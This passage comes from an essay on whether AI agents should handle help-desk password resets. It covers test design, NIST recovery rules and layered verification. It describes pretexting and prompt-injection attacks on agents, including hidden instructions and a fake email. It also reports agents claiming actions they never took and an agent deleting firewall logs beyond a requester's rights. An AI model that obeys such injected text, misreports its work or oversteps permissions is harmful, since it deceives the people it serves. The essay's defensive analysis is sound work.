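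Sharing a system can be harmful even without an attacker. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that employers screening job applicants can make worse decisions overall if they all adopt one algorithm, even when it is more accurate than the method each would use alone. The model concerns employers ranking the same candidates, so it doesn't transfer directly to password resets. A closer parallel is the risk that every system refuses the same honest people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that systems trained on the same data reliably concentrated bad outcomes on the same individuals. Results for systems built on the same general model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it.

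A locked-out employee with an unusual story can now call back and hope to reach a more flexible technician. Calling back also helps pretexters, so help desks might want to prevent it. But if every copy of an agent refuses the same honest caller, she needs another way to get help.

A good reply to all this is that a company can correct every copy of an agent at once, so an attack that fools them all today could fool none of them tomorrow. The agent can also log every attempt. Correcting 1,000 clerks takes training, and at Twente the benefit of a warning seemed to vanish within two weeks, so clerks might keep making the same mistake for years. Respondents to the British government's 2025 call for evidence on self-driving cars named learning across a whole fleet as something only automated vehicles can do.

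The reply depends on someone noticing the attack. A successful pretext looks like an ordinary reset in the log, and the Instagram takeovers continued for more than six weeks by Meta's own dates. The correction also has to work without creating new errors, and it may not, since the same five safety rules had very different effects on two models in SEA. Total losses depend on how many accounts attackers can take per hour and how many hours pass before someone stops them, so if an agent lets attackers take accounts quickly, someone has to catch the failure quickly.

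Shared models can also spread a failure beyond one company. Reed and colleagues quote a warning from a review for the UK's financial regulator that changes in shared models and cloud platforms "can affect multiple firms simultaneously". A single firm's error rate, whether for human staff or AI agents, would not measure that risk.

### A fair test

A company deciding whether to replace its staff with an AI agent should compare the agent with the best existing human process, because that is the company's alternative. The agent should also have to stay within a fixed limit on losses, since an agent that performs well on average could still lose every account to a single pretexting script. Both standards require better tests than those done so far.

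Human baselines in AI research are often missing or poorly described. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Of the 49 that included a human baseline, only one stated a time limit for participants and only one stated their screen resolution. A 2025 review of human baselines by Wei and colleagues found small or convenience samples, different test questions for people and models, and no estimates of uncertainty. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), who cite that review in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, conclude that a claim of "human level" often depends on the benchmark and on who took part.

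They still want to compare AI with people, but on scales that show what share of the world's population could do a task. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) likewise proposes a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. That sample suits a study of general ability, but a help-desk test should recruit working technicians, since most people have never done the job.

People and agents should get the same scripts, the same authority and the same tools, such as the directory, the account records and a way to call back. If the agent can reset a password alone but a technician needs a manager's approval, the test compares two approval rules. The channel should match too, so a company that plans to use the agent in a chat window should also test its technicians by chat.

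Whether people should be allowed AI assistance depends on what the test is for. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for building AI applications, let human participants use an AI coding assistant. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with experts at choosing experiments, did not let the experts use AI to design experiments or interpret results. A help desk should test its staff with whatever tools they use at work, because the agent would replace both the staff and their tools.

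The two benchmarks also show how much a human baseline depends on who is chosen. *AppSci-Bench* had two people attempt each task, and its AI agent did worse than the better of the two on most tasks, though neither side was consistently ahead overall. *TasteVal* paid 24 experts to read up on their field before they started and used the best attempt on each task as the baseline. A help-desk test should report how the average technician and the best desk performed, and the spread between them.

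Using the same scripts on people and agents may not test them equally, because a script tends to exploit the weaknesses of whoever it was developed against. A story refined on people may exploit embarrassment, while one refined on a model may contain hidden instructions that a person would dismiss. If all the scripts come from old fraud cases, the agent may look safer than it is. Testers should therefore have equal time to develop scripts against people and against the agent, use every script on both, and report the results separately for each set of scripts.

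Most callers in the test should be honest, and some should be hard to verify, like an employee whose phone number has changed. At a realistic base rate of 1%, a test would need 30,000 calls to include 300 pretexters. A company can test the agent with a higher share of pretexters and then recalculate the totals for its real base rate, provided the agent's behaviour doesn't change when attacks are common. This is riskier with staff, because technicians who meet a pretexter every hour will become suspicious. It would be better to mix occasional test calls into their normal work over several months.

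The number of pretext calls limits what the test can show. If none of 300 succeeds, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. To reliably distinguish a 5% false acceptance rate from a 3% one, the company would need about 1,500 pretext calls to each side. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any important differences between the human and AI tests. Companies that publish help-desk results should report the same details.

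The results should include false acceptances, false refusals and the loss per failure, because one can improve while another gets worse. When He and colleagues added hidden instructions to the attacks in SEA, attacks on Kimi 2.5 succeeded nearly twice as often, but the average loss per task fell from ¥864 to ¥577. They explain that the instructions cut short the attacker's gradual escalation to larger sums.

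To measure the effect of repeated attempts, testers should let some attackers try 10 or 100 times and report how the chance of at least one success grows. They should also replay every script that worked on other technicians and in new conversations with the agent. This would show how often a script that succeeds once succeeds again, which none of the tests on help-desk staff or agents has measured.

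The table gives invented results from such a test.

| Measure | Staff | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pretexters let in at the first try | 5% | 3% |
| Honest callers turned away | 4% | 2% |
| Average loss per false acceptance | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Replays of a successful script that worked | 10% | 90% |

The agent makes fewer errors of both kinds. Against 1,000 unrelated pretexters, it would lose $60,000 and the staff would lose $100,000. But if one of those pretexters then replayed a successful script 100 times, the agent would lose another $180,000 and the staff another $20,000, making the agent's total losses twice the staff's. The totals are equal at 25 replays, so this agent is the better choice only if the company can stop an attack before the 25th replay.

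## Should the agent's judgement or external verification carry the load?

An agent that resets a password because it believes a story will probably do the same for the next person who tells that story. A company can try to make the agent harder to convince, or it can build its systems so that convincing the agent isn't enough to get a reset. It can also do both, but it must then decide which prevails when the agent believes a caller who fails the external check.

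### One request at two help desks

Suppose Marta Lind types her two requests, for a new password and for login codes on her new phone, into a chat window. At one company, the agent decides:

1. The agent asks for her employee number, date of birth and manager's name, and compares the answers with the staff record.
2. It considers whether her story makes sense.
3. If it is satisfied, it tells the login system to reset the password and register the phone.
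4. The login system obeys, because the agent has the authority to make both changes.

The login system receives the same command whether the agent checked carefully, skipped the questions or followed an instruction that a pretexter had hidden in the chat.

At another company, the agent only takes down the request:

1. The agent asks which account she can't get into, what she has lost and what she still has. It then files a request, which is all that its own access allows.
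2. A separate program looks up the ways of reaching Marta Lind that were on record before the chat began, such as a passkey on her work laptop or her phone number.
3. The program contacts her that way, tells her exactly what somebody has asked for, and waits for her to confirm it.
4. It checks the staff records to see whether she still works there and whether her job carries the access she wants.
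5. It makes the change and notifies her at the other addresses it has for her.

A passkey is a secret key stored on a device. The device uses it to answer a challenge from the genuine login page without revealing the key, so Marta Lind couldn't read the key out to a caller even if she wanted to.

The software makes no change unless someone confirms the request. A pretexter may persuade the agent that payroll closes at five and that the chief executive has approved an exception, but the agent has no command that skips the confirmation. A written instruction to verify first is much weaker, since the agents in SEA had one and still checked only about one claim in seven. Software that required a passed check before acting would also have stopped the nine unauthenticated SIM swaps.

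The program has to choose the channel from its own records, not from the conversation. Krebs on Security reports that Meta's assistant sent a code to an email address the attacker had just supplied, so the code could prove only that the attacker controlled that address. The program also has to get the confirmation directly from the device, because agents sometimes report actions they haven't taken.

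### What each check can establish

The technician's three questions were whether the requester was lying, whether she was Marta Lind, and whether Marta Lind was entitled to what the requester asked for. Few checks help answer more than one of them.

| Check | Is the requester lying? | Is it Marta Lind? | Is she entitled to this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's reading of the story | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | No evidence |
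| Date of birth, manager's name | No evidence | Shows only that the requester knows the facts | No evidence |
| Passkey or registered device | No evidence | Strong evidence, if she still has the device | No evidence |
| Call to the number on file | Can expose a request she never made | Strong evidence, if she still has the number | No evidence |
| Staff and permission records | Can contradict a false claim about her job | No evidence | Strong evidence, if the records are current |
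| Her manager, reached through the directory | Can contradict the story | Some evidence, if the manager contacts her | Strong evidence, within the manager's authority |

A passkey doesn't show whether someone is telling the truth. This is mostly an advantage, since a legitimate employee may lie about how she lost her phone. When a check does expose a lie, it uses information from a source other than the liar, which is how people usually discover lies outside the laboratory.

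Companies can easily forget to check what a requester is entitled to do once the requester has proved who they are. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber-security agencies from five countries wrote together, gives the example of an agent that installs software updates. An insider whose identity is not in doubt asks it to apply a patch to every device and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its own permissions cover the logs, even though the insider's do not. To prevent this, the system has to check each action against the requester's permissions rather than the agent's.

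### What the identity standard requires

The most detailed public rules for account recovery are in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). NIST writes them for US government services, and private companies can choose to follow them. They recognise four ways to recover an account:

- a saved code, which the owner printed or wrote down in advance
- an issued code, which the service sends to a postal address, email address or phone number on record
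- a recovery contact, a trusted person whom the owner named earlier and who receives a code to pass on
- repeated identity proofing, in which the owner goes through the identity checks from enrolment again

One code is not enough for an account that normally needs two proofs to log in, like Marta Lind's. Its owner must supply two codes obtained by different methods, supply one code and a proof that still works, or repeat the identity proofing. A code sent by text and another sent by email would not qualify, because both are issued codes and count as the same method.

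If Marta Lind remembers her old password, she can therefore recover the account with that and a code texted to the number on file. If she has forgotten it, she needs the texted code and something like a saved code. A help desk that relied only on a call to the number on file would fall short of NIST's standard, although it would do much better than one that relied on a date of birth.

The easiest case is when the passkey on her laptop still works. NIST then treats the new phone as an addition to the account rather than a recovery, and requires her to log in at the account's usual level of security before adding it. NIST also advises services to encourage people to keep at least two separate ways to log in, so that fewer need recovery.

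In its volume on enrolment, NIST bans the use of knowledge questions to verify identity, and it adds that knowing a Social Security number is not evidence of identity. It does let services use such questions to look for fraud, so a wrong answer can presumably still count against a requester. Services must also prevent failed applicants from working out which of their details were correct. The AT&T clerk who told a caller whether each guess was getting closer would have broken this rule.

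Every recovery must trigger a notice to the owner, with instructions for anyone who did not request it. Because an attacker who receives the recovery code may also receive the notice, NIST requires the service to send a letter as well if the code went to the owner's only notification address other than a postal one. The letter might arrive days after a pretexter has finished with the account, so it does more to limit damage than to prevent it.

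NIST lets a service add its own account recovery method, such as talking to one of its agents, if it bases the method on a documented risk analysis. But the recovery options for accounts that need two proofs do not include talking to anyone.

### What the guidance on AI agents adds

NIST's recovery rules specify what proof a service needs but not how much power to give the software that handles the request. In their 2026 guidance, the six agencies advise designers or operators to decide which actions need human approval, and never to leave that decision to the agent. They also recommend limits that the agent cannot override, and a fresh check of identity and permission for every request.

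One of their scenarios shows why the check has to be fresh. A customer-support agent receives broad permissions at startup, and the system keeps relying on that approval. An attacker who takes over a connected scheduling tool can then use sensitive account functions without further checks. A help desk would have the same problem if one successful login by Marta Lind let the agent change other people's accounts for the rest of the day.

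The agencies also say organisations should use AI agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, that rules out an agent that can reset passwords by itself. An agent that can only file requests comes closer to meeting this standard, although it still sees some personal information.

Standards for giving agents limited authority are less mature. In February 2026, NIST was still asking companies in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) which standards existed or were emerging. That October, Booth (2026) set out design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. NIST points out that companies can already issue narrow, temporary tokens, which are digital permits that one program shows to another. The help-desk agent's token could let it file a recovery request for one account and do nothing else.

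OpenAI recommends placing an agent under the same controls as a human employee in its position. Its example is a support worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to mislead the worker, so separate software caps how much any one customer can receive. OpenAI has good reason for this caution, since the fake follow-up email about last Thursday's meeting worked half the time when OpenAI tested it with one particular user request.

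### What judgement can do

Training can teach an agent to check more often. In Chinese, the small model Qwen3-8B verified 9.9% of an attacker's checkable claims before He and colleagues trained it and 24.7% afterwards. The trained model also completed 77.5% of legitimate requests after checking them. Rewarding each useful step helped. In a smaller test, a version trained that way verified 25.2% of claims, compared with 14.2% for a version rewarded only for how whole conversations turned out.

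Despite these gains, the trained model left three-quarters of claims unchecked, and 38.8% of attacks succeeded. More training did not steadily improve it. Between the fifth and seventh rounds, the share of attacks that succeeded in the smaller test rose from 40% to 45%, and the model checked less. A company would have to test every new version, whereas a rule in the login system stays the same when the company changes models.

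OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human employee, though using one may not be practical or affordable for every job. But according to Fortune (2025), the company has also written that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". An agent that resists deception better than any technician could still be inadequate as the only protection for an account that thousands of attackers can try to take over.

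Judgement is also useful during a conversation. In *Social Engineering Detection Moves Into the Live Conversation*, Townsend (2026) reports that companies are adopting AI tools that look for deepfakes in real time, because there is little evidence that awareness training works against social engineering. Attacks are hard to detect from words alone. OpenAI finds that filters between an agent and the outside world usually miss well-developed attacks, since spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie.

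Such a tool can still help if a flag leads to an extra check instead of a refusal. Suppose it flags half of all pretexters and 1% of honest callers. In 1,000 calls with 10 pretexters, it would flag 5 pretexters and about 10 honest people. Refusing all 15 would be unfair to most of them, but asking each for one more proof would be a small inconvenience. The tool can also use signals unrelated to the caller's story. NIST's list includes the device, the network address, typing rhythm, and how often similar requests arrive. Frequent similar requests could reveal that somebody is using one script against many accounts.

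### A genuine customer with a fraudster on the phone

The best argument for judgement comes from requests made by the account's real owner. For example, a bank customer might get a call from a "fraud investigator" and then ask to move all his savings to a "safe" account that a criminal controls. He logs in with his passkey, his face matches his identity card, and he is entitled to move his own money, so every check of identity and entitlement passes.

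NIST says authentication can do virtually nothing about customers who deliberately help an attacker. This man is a victim, not an accomplice, but authentication has the same difficulty with him because his login is genuine. The evidence of fraud is in what he has been told and what he is about to do. An agent could ask, as a human bank clerk would, who suggested the transfer and whether that person told him to keep it secret. The fraudster may have coached him on how to answer the agent or the clerk.

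The bank could also use a fixed rule, such as holding any large first payment to a new recipient for a day, whether or not the agent noticed anything odd. This would protect customers whom the agent fails to question, but it would also delay many honest house deposits. The agent could use its judgement to refine the rule, extending the delay or calling in a human specialist when the conversation sounds like a scam.

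In all of these uses, judgement adds a precaution. If it could also remove one, a pretexter would benefit from winning the agent's trust. A sensible rule is to let the agent add checks when it is suspicious but never skip one because it is confident. However, an agent as wary as GPT-5.4 was in SEA could send half the company to human review, so the company would need to measure how often its agent raises doubts and how often those doubts are justified.

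### What two layers achieve

Suppose an agent wrongly accepts 20% of pretexters and an external check wrongly passes 2%. The company requires both to approve a request. If the two fail independently, the share of pretexters who get through is

0.20 × 0.02 = 0.004, or 0.4%

Attacks succeed 20% of the time against the agent alone, 2% against the check alone, and 0.4% against both together. Adding the check therefore cuts successful attacks fifty-fold, while adding the agent cuts them five-fold, which is a smaller reduction but still worthwhile.

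Now suppose that the attacker already controls the channel, perhaps through a SIM swap. The check passes every time, so the agent is the only remaining defence and 20% of these attackers get in. In general, if a share c of pretexters control the channel and the rest face the ordinary check, the success rate is

0.20 × [c + (1 − c) × 0.02]

| Pretexters who control the channel | Get past the agent | Get past the check | Get past both |
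|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 20% | 11.8% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 20% | 51% | 10.2% |
| All | 20% | 100% | 20% |

If only one pretexter in ten controls the channel, attacks succeed six times as often as simple multiplication suggests. A company that tests its check with callers who don't control the channel will therefore overestimate how well the check works.

The calculation also assumes that attackers who defeat the check are no better than others at fooling the agent. Someone who can arrange a SIM swap is probably well prepared in other ways. If the 2% who pass the check fool the agent 80% of the time, the combined rate is 1.6% instead of 0.4%.

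Repeated attempts weaken the agent's contribution further. A pretexter who can try ten different stories, each with an independent 20% chance of fooling the agent, has an 89% chance that at least one will work. Trying again doesn't give the pretexter Marta Lind's laptop, so if the same 2% of pretexters can pass the check however often they try, about 1.8% now get past both the agent and the check, almost as many as the check would let through by itself. This is the main reason to rely more on the check than on the agent's judgement. The company still needs to limit attempts, because only the agent can stop an attacker who has captured the channel.

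A second agent reading the same conversation would not be a good substitute for the check. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. If two agents each accept 20% of pretexters and fail independently, 4% get past both. If both accept exactly the same pretexters, as two copies of one model might, 20% still get through.

Honest callers must also pass both layers. If the agent wrongly turns away 5% of them and, independently, 10% can't complete the check, 14.5% will fail at least one layer. The company can reduce that number by sending callers the agent doubts to a human reviewer instead of refusing them.

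### When the attacker has the channel

An attacker can gain control of a phone number, an email account or a person. In SEA, He and colleagues observed that agents went ahead with more confidence after they called a "family member" and heard an accomplice confirm the story. A check that the attacker controls can therefore be worse than no check, because it removes whatever doubt the agent had.

The best reply is to use several channels that an attacker is unlikely to control at once, and to distrust any that changed recently. NIST requires codes from different methods. It also recommends checking whether a phone number has just moved to a new user or device, and how long an account has existed without major changes. Those checks would catch a pretexter who took over Marta Lind's number this morning, but they might also flag the real Marta Lind, who has just bought a new phone. She would then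 need her laptop or a saved code.

A pretexter doesn't always need technical skill to capture a channel. They can start a reset, ring Marta Lind claiming to be from IT, and ask her to approve the message on her screen. NIST also lists MFA fatigue, which wears the owner down with repeated prompts. A message that reads "Someone has asked to register a new phone to your account" gives her a better chance of noticing the fraud than one that reads only "Approve?", but some people will approve it anyway. A passkey that she has to use on the company's own login page is harder to abuse this way than a code she can read out.

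### When the registered device was never hers

External verification shows that the requester controls whatever the company has on record. If the record is wrong, the check will confirm the wrong person. NIST gives the example of an attacker who intercepts a login device on its way to its owner. A criminal hired under a false name would also pass every later check, because the passkey belongs to the person the company enrolled.

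A company can respond by putting more effort into enrolment, when it usually has more time than on a call about a locked account. For example, it might hand over the first device in person after inspecting an identity document. It also has to protect every later change with a check at least as strong as the one the new device will replace. Registering a phone is a more dangerous request than resetting a password, because a pretexter who gets only a password still needs the login code, while one who registers a phone can pass the next check as Marta Lind.

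### When everything is lost

Some honest people will have no way left to confirm their identity. IDPro, a professional association for identity specialists, gives the example of a Reddit user who permanently loses their account after losing the password, the backup codes and the devices that prove who they are. That may be acceptable for a forum account if it keeps attackers out, but it would be absurd for an employee's payroll account or somebody's pension.

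A flexible human or agent seems most valuable when someone has lost every usual means of proving their identity, but this is also when a pretexter would most want flexibility. "I've lost everything" is an effective pretext because it explains in advance why every check will fail. The alternative to flexibility is to establish identity again from the beginning. An employee can visit an office, or a manager who knows her can join a video call that the help desk arranges through the directory. The manager should also ask about something recent that only the two of them know, because a familiar face or voice is weaker evidence than it used to be.

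NIST allows repeated identity proofing only for accounts whose owners originally proved their identity. Owners of anonymous accounts have no proven identity to check against, so they depend on saved codes or recovery contacts. For government services, NIST also requires an easy way to complain about failed checks, and recommends offering people who fail an automated fraud check a "trusted referee", a trained person who can consider their case. The referee must receive a summary of what failed, which is better than having someone sympathetic consider the case without knowing about the earlier attempts.

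### When the check takes too long

NIST accepts that account recovery will be less convenient than logging in and may involve a long wait. A code sent by text expires after 10 minutes, but one sent by post within the contiguous United States can remain valid for 21 days. Someone whose payroll closes at five can't wait for the post, but the company can often handle the urgent task separately. A colleague with the right authority could approve the payroll while Marta Lind waits for her account.

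An invented example illustrates the cost of external verification. Suppose a help desk handles 1,000 requests a month, 10 of them from pretexters, and 100 honest employees can't complete the automatic check. Each of those employees needs a 20-minute video call with a technician who costs $40 an hour, so the calls cost about $1,300 a month. If each employee also loses two hours of work at the same rate, the total is about $9,300.

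Without the check, the agent would let in 2 of the 10 pretexters. With it, the agent would let in 0.04, assuming the two layers fail independently. The company therefore pays about $4,800 for each false acceptance it prevents. If half the pretexters controlled the channel, the cost would rise to about $9,500. Either amount would be well worth paying to protect an account that could lead to a loss like the one Clorox alleges, but not an account that can only book meeting rooms.

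### Dividing the work

Human review also needs safeguards. A reviewer who only reads the transcript is also guessing whether a stranger is honest, and some IRS employees complied after their managers approved the request. Reviewers should obtain new evidence, for example by repeating the identity proofing or calling someone through the directory. Staff can also be dishonest, and NIST requires controls against employees who help an attacker, so the most powerful accounts may need two reviewers. The company should keep the number of reviews low enough for reviewers to consider each one carefully.

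The six agencies recommend sorting an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and how easily they can be reversed. A reset is easy to reverse, but nobody can recall the files that a pretexter copied in the meantime. It also matters whether a request grants access or removes it. NIST requires only one proof, such as a backup password, from someone reporting a lost device, and notes that leaving a stolen device active is usually worse than blocking one by mistake. An agent could accept even weaker evidence for a short suspension, as long as unblocking the device requires the full check and the software limits how many devices one requester can block.

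The table applies these considerations to typical requests. A company would adjust it to its own losses and enforce the last column in software.

| Request | Harm if the requester is a pretexter | Can the company undo it? | What should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours, how to install an app | Almost none | Not needed | Agent's judgement |
| Small refund | Small | Partly | Agent's judgement, up to a cap set in software |
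| Suspend a phone reported lost | Owner locked out for a while | Yes | Agent's judgement, with a limit on suspensions |
| Reset a password | Access to the account, unless it needs a second proof | The reset, but not any copying of data | Verification |
| Register a new phone or recovery address | Lasting control of the account | Only after someone notices | Verification through an older channel, with notices to the others |
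| Send someone their personal file | Permanent loss of privacy | No | Verification |
| Recover an account after losing every credential | Control of the account | Only after someone notices | Human review, with identity proofing repeated |
| Reset an administrator's login | Control of many accounts | Rarely in full | Verification and human review |
| Large first payment to a new recipient | Loss of savings, even if the customer is genuine | Often not | Verification and a delay, with human review if the agent suspects a scam |
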